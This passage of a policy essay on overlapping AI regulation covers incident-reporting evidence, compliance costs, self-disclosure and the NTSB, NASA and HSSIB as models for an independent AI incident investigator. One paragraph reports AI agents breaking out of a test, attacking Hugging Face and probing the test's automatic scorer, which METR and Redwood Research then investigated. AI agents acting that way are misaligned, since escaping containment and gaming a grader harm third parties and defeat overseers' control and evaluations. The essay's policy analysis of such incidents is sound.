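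They then checked each incident against provisions of the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Software did the coding by searching news reports and database entries for words about monitoring, notification, recalls and so on. The main results were:

- 77.1% of incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on sale
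- 9.8% counted as non-compliant under at least two of the three frameworks
- people outside the company, such as journalists, users and regulators, detected 95% of incidents
- of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, 92.2% had too little public evidence to classify

Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that several sets of rules do not automatically provide a safety net. That may be true, but their data can't establish it. They compared three texts, one of them voluntary, and did not record how many authorities had power over each company or whether any of them acted. They also had no comparable group of incidents under a single set of rules.

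"Non-compliant" also doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems has not yet taken effect. A news story that doesn't mention monitoring is poor evidence that none took place. The researchers acknowledge that missing documents may reflect a reporting limitation, and they list a comparison with expert coding as future work.

Their most striking result is that 87.5% of incidents detected by internal monitoring counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the others. Much of this gap probably comes from the method, because the way an incident was detected was one of the signs of monitoring used to code compliance. Only 24 incidents were detected by internal monitoring, and companies that monitor their systems may also be better run in other ways.

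The finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents is more useful, but it covers only incidents that became public. Faults that a company finds and quietly fixes will rarely appear in the database. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% and automated monitors presumably caught most of the rest. Those were production faults, many of them probably harmless to the public, so both figures can be right.

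The records are also hard to compare across countries or years. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm. There is no agreed rule on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A study that counted the vendor's faulty update as one incident in one country and three in another could find a difference between regulators where none existed.

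The records modestly support one argument for overlap. If outsiders find most of the failures that become public, several authorities that hear from different outsiders should learn of more failures than a single authority would.

### Compliance costs

The evidence on costs is stronger. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) studied what happens to American companies when several federal agencies regulate the same topic. They used software to sort the contents of the US government's daily journal of rules and notices from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, and measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies. They then used each company's annual reports to estimate how much each topic mattered to it. The data contain 60,573 observations, each covering one company in one year.

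Companies more exposed to fragmented regulation had higher overheads, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth, though the effects were small. In the study's 2022 manuscript, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a rise in overheads of 3.8% of a standard deviation. Productivity in the following year fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation and return on assets by about 5%. These results control for the total amount of regulation, so they do not simply reflect that some industries have more rules.

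Conflicting requirements seemed to cost companies more than duplicate ones. When agencies wrote documents together, the harm to companies was significantly smaller. This is probably the most practical finding in the research on overlap, because it suggests that authorities can keep their separate powers and still remove much of the cost by agreeing on what they ask for. If the data protection authority and the insurance supervisor issued joint instructions on using health data in pricing, the insurer would save more than if they only shared its paperwork.

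A recent American example fits this pattern. In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began issuing rules to protect workers from certain chemicals, while the workplace safety agency's standards stayed in force. Bloomberg Law's *Dueling Workplace Safety Rules From Agencies Create Confusion* (2025) quotes a lawyer who says the extra agency confuses companies that are used to dealing with one. The complaint is about unclear rules rather than the number of forms, though lawyers who advise on the rules have an interest in calling them confusing.

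The study finds associations within companies over time. The results held when the researchers left out companies that had changed a lot, but something else could still explain part of them. The study also measures only what fragmentation costs companies. If the extra agency prevented accidents, the data would not include that benefit, so the results can't show that overlap does the public more harm than good.

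The evidence also shows that companies with more fragmented regulators spent less on lobbying, perhaps because it was less clear whom to lobby. This fits one argument for overlap, that several regulators are harder to capture than one, but lower spending does not prove that companies had less influence.

The largest AI developers can probably absorb these costs, since a legal team for each set of rules is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Smaller vendors would have more trouble. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that fragmentation deterred new companies from entering an industry and pushed small ones out. The same effect in AI could leave hospitals and insurers with fewer vendors to choose from.

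### Disclosure

The best evidence on reducing penalties for self-reported violations comes from American environmental law. Under its final Audit Policy, issued in 1995, the EPA reduces or removes civil penalties for violations that a facility discovers through its own documented audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*).

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. On average, these facilities afterwards had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less under the Clean Air Act. But both effects appeared only at facilities with clean records. Facilities with a history of violations showed no clear improvement, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny of them.

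This result is encouraging for discounts, but facilities chose to take part, so the good ones may have been planning to improve anyway. It also weakens the case for treating every company the same. A discount may be worth offering widely because it helps regulators learn about violations, but fewer inspections should be reserved for companies with good records.

Companies also seem to need some pressure before they disclose violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008), a study of how enforcement affected the decision to disclose, suggests that the EPA had to put substantial resources into enforcement to get companies to take part. This is not settled, because earlier work found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made disclosure more likely. Other researchers suspect that companies rarely disclose their most serious violations because the discount is a bad deal for them.

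Only one agency promises leniency under the Audit Policy, so this evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the deterrence model's prediction that a developer won't report if only one of three authorities offers a discount. A study of companies that needed leniency from several agencies would be much more useful.

The finding about clean records is also difficult to use for AI. A factory may run similar equipment for decades, giving its inspectors years of results, but an AI developer may have replaced its main model twice since an authority last checked the company. Each authority knows only part of the developer's history. The data protection authority may know about past leaks and the device authority about past injuries, so they would need to combine their records before deciding whether the developer deserved more trust.

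### Actual safety

The clearest evidence that inspections make people safer concerns a single agency. California's workplace safety regulator chose some companies for inspection at random, which makes it much easier to attribute later differences between companies to the inspections. Claims Journal's *Study* (2012) reports that inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected companies and were no more likely to cut jobs, lose sales or go out of business.

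This result measures only the effect of the first inspector. If a second agency's inspections cut the remaining injuries by the same share, the total reduction would be about 18%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the company would already have fixed many of the hazards the second inspector looked for. It could be higher if the agencies looked for different hazards, as a privacy regulator and a device regulator would.

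Other research on workplace safety again compares different inspectors rather than different numbers of them. Some American states enforce safety rules that the federal government enforces elsewhere. In *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, Morantz found that state inspectors on construction sites used traditional enforcement tools more sparingly than federal ones. This resembles the pattern in banking, but it does not show what would happen if both inspected the same site.

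Authorities could test whether joint visits reduce harm from AI by randomly assigning hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to a visit from one authority or a joint visit from two, then comparing the harm to patients afterwards. There are enough deployers for such a test, but too few companies make the most capable models to form comparable groups, so the evidence on those companies will probably remain a handful of cases.

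In the two best documented cases, Grok and ChatGPT, the timing of changes can at least be set beside the regulators' steps.

| Regulator's step | What the company did | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 | xAI introduced its first restrictions on 8 January | 3 days |
| Ofcom opened a formal case on 12 January | xAI extended its block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January | 2 days |
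| Canada's commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine, in findings published in June | The companies refused, but promised audits and regular reports | – |
| Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT's processing of data on 30 March 2023 | OpenAI suspended the service in Italy and made changes | Weeks |
| Four Canadian offices began a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023 | OpenAI added safeguards before the offices reported in 2026 | Up to 3 years |

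The fastest changes came near a regulator's first contact or an emergency order, not near its final findings. This timing is only weak evidence that early pressure matters most, because bad publicity and ordinary product development could explain many of the same changes.

The cases are even less informative about the number of regulators. Both Ofcom and the ICO had contacted the companies before Grok's first restrictions, so nobody can tell whether one regulator would have been enough. Italy's ban on ChatGPT suggests that a quick response does not require several authorities, though it may require one that can act without waiting for the others.

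## An independent body to establish the facts

In aviation, a technical body has long investigated accidents and recommended changes, leaving penalties to regulators and courts. Under the same arrangement for AI, one team would examine the faulty system once, and each authority would then apply its own law to the results. By contrast, the Canadian offices that reported jointly on ChatGPT both gathered the evidence and decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

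The hope is that people will be more open with an investigator who can't punish them. Three existing organisations work roughly this way, but each protects different things.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 involving railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It does this with about 400 staff, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. It determines the probable cause of an accident but not who is to blame or liable.

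Companies have to cooperate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), investigators can enter property, copy records, take wreckage and question anyone who knows about the accident. They can also subpoena evidence or testimony, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. An airline must keep the wreckage and all related records, including internal memos. It may move the wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and if possible it must first record where everything was. Under the U.S. Code, knowingly hiding part of a crashed aircraft can lead to ten years in prison.

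The NTSB's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected. The NTSB has first access to wreckage and witnesses, and it alone decides how to test the evidence. Other agencies can also investigate, but they should coordinate with the NTSB to avoid repeating its work. They exchange facts with the NTSB but have no say in determining the probable cause.

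The NTSB needs fewer staff because it borrows experts from the companies involved, which it calls parties. These experts can't be lawyers or represent claimants or insurers, and NTSB rules forbid them to withhold relevant information. They help collect the facts and check the factual reports, but they don't take part in the analysis. A manufacturer's engineers could still steer the investigation, since they know the product better than anyone else. An investigator of AI failures would face the same risk with a vendor's engineers and would probably need them even more.

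Each major investigation produces factual reports by the investigators, which go into a public file, and a report by the Board itself, which gives the probable cause. No one may use any part of the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) explains that the factual reports are admissible and that staff may testify about what they found but not give opinions. Courts enforce the ban on using the Board's report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge threw out both a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

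As worded, the ban applies only to lawsuits for damages, so it does not stop a regulator from using a Board report to support a fine.

### NASA's aviation reports

The NTSB mostly starts work after an accident. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs, also collects reports of mistakes and near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others submit reports voluntarily, and NASA regularly publishes findings based on them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can penalise them, started the programme in 1975 but soon handed the reports to NASA because it thought people would tell a third party more.

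FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protection. NASA deletes the names and returns a dated receipt to the person who reported. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement case. If it learns of the same violation in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
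- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

Reports about crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.

According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the system has received over 2 million reports since 1976. That suggests people trust it, though it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. The protection for people who file reports was controversial at first. In the 1970s, the FAA believed that the immunity then offered kept it from enforcing its rules properly.

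Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. NASA's system would need some changes to work for AI. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. An engineer at an AI company has no licence and is more likely to fear the employer, so the law would also have to protect the engineer's job. Any promise to the company would have to come from every authority with power over the failure, because a promise from only one, like a discount from only one, would not make self-reporting worthwhile.

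Such a system would supplement the mandatory reports, not replace them. A workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, made the same distinction in May. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026) separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notices to a government body.

### England's protected evidence

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England. It opened in its present form in 2023 and was modelled on the UK's air accident investigators. The *Health and Care Act 2022* lets its investigators enter premises, seize equipment and require anyone to answer questions or hand over documents. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, but people may refuse if the answer could incriminate them.

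HSSIB publishes a report with the facts, its analysis and recommendations. In the report, it can't assign blame or name people who were involved or gave evidence unless they agree. Anyone who receives a recommendation must state in writing what they propose to do, but the Act does not require them to follow the recommendation.

Authorities can reuse much less from HSSIB's investigations than from those in the United States. HSSIB's reports are inadmissible in civil and criminal cases, employment tribunals and regulators' proceedings. The High Court can make an exception if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety. HSSIB must also keep its unpublished evidence, including interviews, secret. HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists limited exceptions, including serious safety risks, the investigation of offences and High Court orders.

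The government nearly ended this independence in 2026, when it planned to move HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals and can prosecute them. The health department's fact sheet *Health Bill* (DHSC, 2026) argued in May that the merger would reduce duplication and make hospitals take the recommendations more seriously. It cited a review which found that investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements.

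The CQC itself warned that, if it merged with HSSIB, one half of the organisation might go to the High Court to obtain a confidential report while the other half fought to keep it secret, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient safety managers worried staff would speak less openly. The government dropped the merger in October, and the bill now preserves HSSIB's status.

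This dispute matters for AI because the cheapest way to create an AI investigator would be to put a technical team inside an existing authority. The team might keep its evidence from the rest of the authority, but a vendor's engineers would have to trust that separation before they said anything useful.

### Proposals for AI

Current proposals for AI are mostly about collecting and sharing reports, but a database of reports can't establish why a system failed. In a 2026 report, The Future Society, a non-profit, called existing ways of sharing information about cross-border AI risks and responding to them inadequate. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) sets out six pillars for a better system. The Future Society wants incident management spread across countries, and it campaigns for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing and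 early warning (The Future Society's *International AI Governance*). Governments would have to let their authorities send confidential reports abroad, and would have to pay for a secure way to do it.

They would also have to agree on which incidents matter internationally. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common criteria and leaves each country to respond under its own law. One of its co-authors works at The Future Society and co-wrote that group's report.

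India's government is planning a national database of system failures, unexpected results and harm from AI in critical infrastructure such as telecoms and power, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning* adds that the reporting system would work closely with CERT-In, India's cybersecurity response team, and with law enforcement. Because law enforcement would be involved, India needs a firm rule like the FAA's on what the police and regulators may do with a report if it wants companies to report without fear of penalties. The database would also need permanent staff to check and classify reports. India's AI Safety Institute could supply some of the technical expertise, since the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) already make it responsible for safety testing and research.

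Supporters and critics of a US federal incident database disagree about how it would affect companies' legal risk. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, told Bloomberg Government that reports could expose companies to litigation, and preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents. A representative of The Future Society replied that a well-designed system would lower the risk, because companies have to show in court that they acted reasonably (Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*). Both could be right, because a report can help a careful company but hurt a careless one. That is why the NTSB's rules on what courts may use are worth copying.

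Private researchers have already independently investigated one AI failure. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that the first public account had described a single system that strayed.

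A detailed reconstruction is possible within weeks, even for a complicated failure. But METR and Redwood are private groups without subpoena powers, so a company that did not want to know what happened could refuse them access. A national investigation board would need the power to demand records from the developer, the deployer and the maker of any underlying model.

### Objections

The ombudsman who handles complaints about the National Health Service objected to the secrecy of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body because protected evidence can hide wrongdoing. PHSO's *Health and Care Bill* (2022) said that the ombudsman would need the High Court's permission to see protected evidence, the first such restriction in the office's 55 years. The best way to meet this objection is to protect less evidence. If an engineer tells the investigator that a manager ignored a warning, the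 interview should stay confidential, but the email containing the warning should not. Regulators could still demand the email and question the manager.

Authorities also need evidence that will hold up on appeal. A report they can't use in their own cases would save them little work, so the American split between facts and conclusions suits them well and England's rules do not. An authority could rely on the test results and dates, then decide for itself whether they amount to a breach. The company must be able to dispute those facts. The factual report should exclude compelled answers, or authorities could use the investigator to get around people's right not to incriminate themselves.

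In the insurer example, a new investigator would also be the fourth or fifth body questioning the companies, which would be worse off unless the others stopped collecting the same evidence. The investigator would be worth creating only if the law gave it first access to the evidence, as it does for the NTSB, and made the authorities use its file before sending their own requests.

The number of AI failures need not overwhelm an investigative body. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). At the NTSB's ratio of staff to cases, about 58 people could handle the 2025 total. The body might need many more staff than that, because many failures never become public and mandatory reporting will uncover more. But it could choose which cases to investigate,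 as HSSIB does, and screen the rest. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for NASA's reporting system, less than 20% of the reports submitted to that system enter its database.

Reproducing a failure may be harder than counting failures. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so investigators may have to ask it a thousand times and report how often the answer is dangerous. They can't do this if the model no longer exists. Systems of many agents are even harder to investigate, because their memory may not preserve enough to trace what each agent did.

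Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully specified what a company must preserve when it stops a system. The power a new investigator needs most urgently is probably the power to order that evidence be preserved. An existing authority could be given this power before a new body is set up.

### The insurer example with one investigator

Suppose such an investigator exists by 2029. On day 0, the insurance supervisor receives the first notice of the leak and alerts the investigator, which orders the insurer and the vendor to preserve their evidence. Nobody knows the cause yet, so the order covers every recent version of the system, its settings, its logs and the records of who approved each change. If the system runs on another company's model, that company must keep the same version of the model available.

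After the hospital case on day 4, the device authority can still order the vendor to switch off the symptom checker without waiting for the investigator. Protecting people comes first, as it does with aircraft wreckage. When the insurer finds the overcharging on day 9, the investigator adds it to the same case. One team is then responsible for the whole failure, which no authority was under the separate laws.

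The investigator runs the tests, with help from engineers at both companies and suggested questions from the authorities. It uses the old and new versions to calculate prices for thousands of invented customers, changing only whether they have the illness. It gives the symptom checker standard descriptions of heart attacks, repeating each one many times. It also checks how customers could open other people's records. The logs contain real health data, so the investigator needs a legal right to use them. American law gives the NTSB this right by treating it as a public health authority.

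The table shows one way to divide the evidence, with the NTSB's rules for facts and something close to HSSIB's for interviews.

| Evidence | Can authorities use it to support a fine? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, faulty version and test results | Yes | No, because they contain health data and trade secrets |
| Factual report | Yes, and the companies can dispute it | Yes, with personal data and trade secrets removed |
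| Interviews with staff | No, unless a court allows it | No |
| Analysis of causes and recommendations | No | Yes |

The insurer and the vendor both check a draft of the factual report. The report might include the findings that the update raised prices for people with the illness by 30%, that the vendor had checked the new prices only on average, and that the insurer's complaints team noticed the problem four days before anyone told the vendor. The data protection authority would still have to decide whether the insurer could lawfully use the health data, and the insurance supervisor would have to decide whether four days was too slow. Either company could contest the facts before any of the authorities, but it would have to explain why it had not corrected them in the draft.
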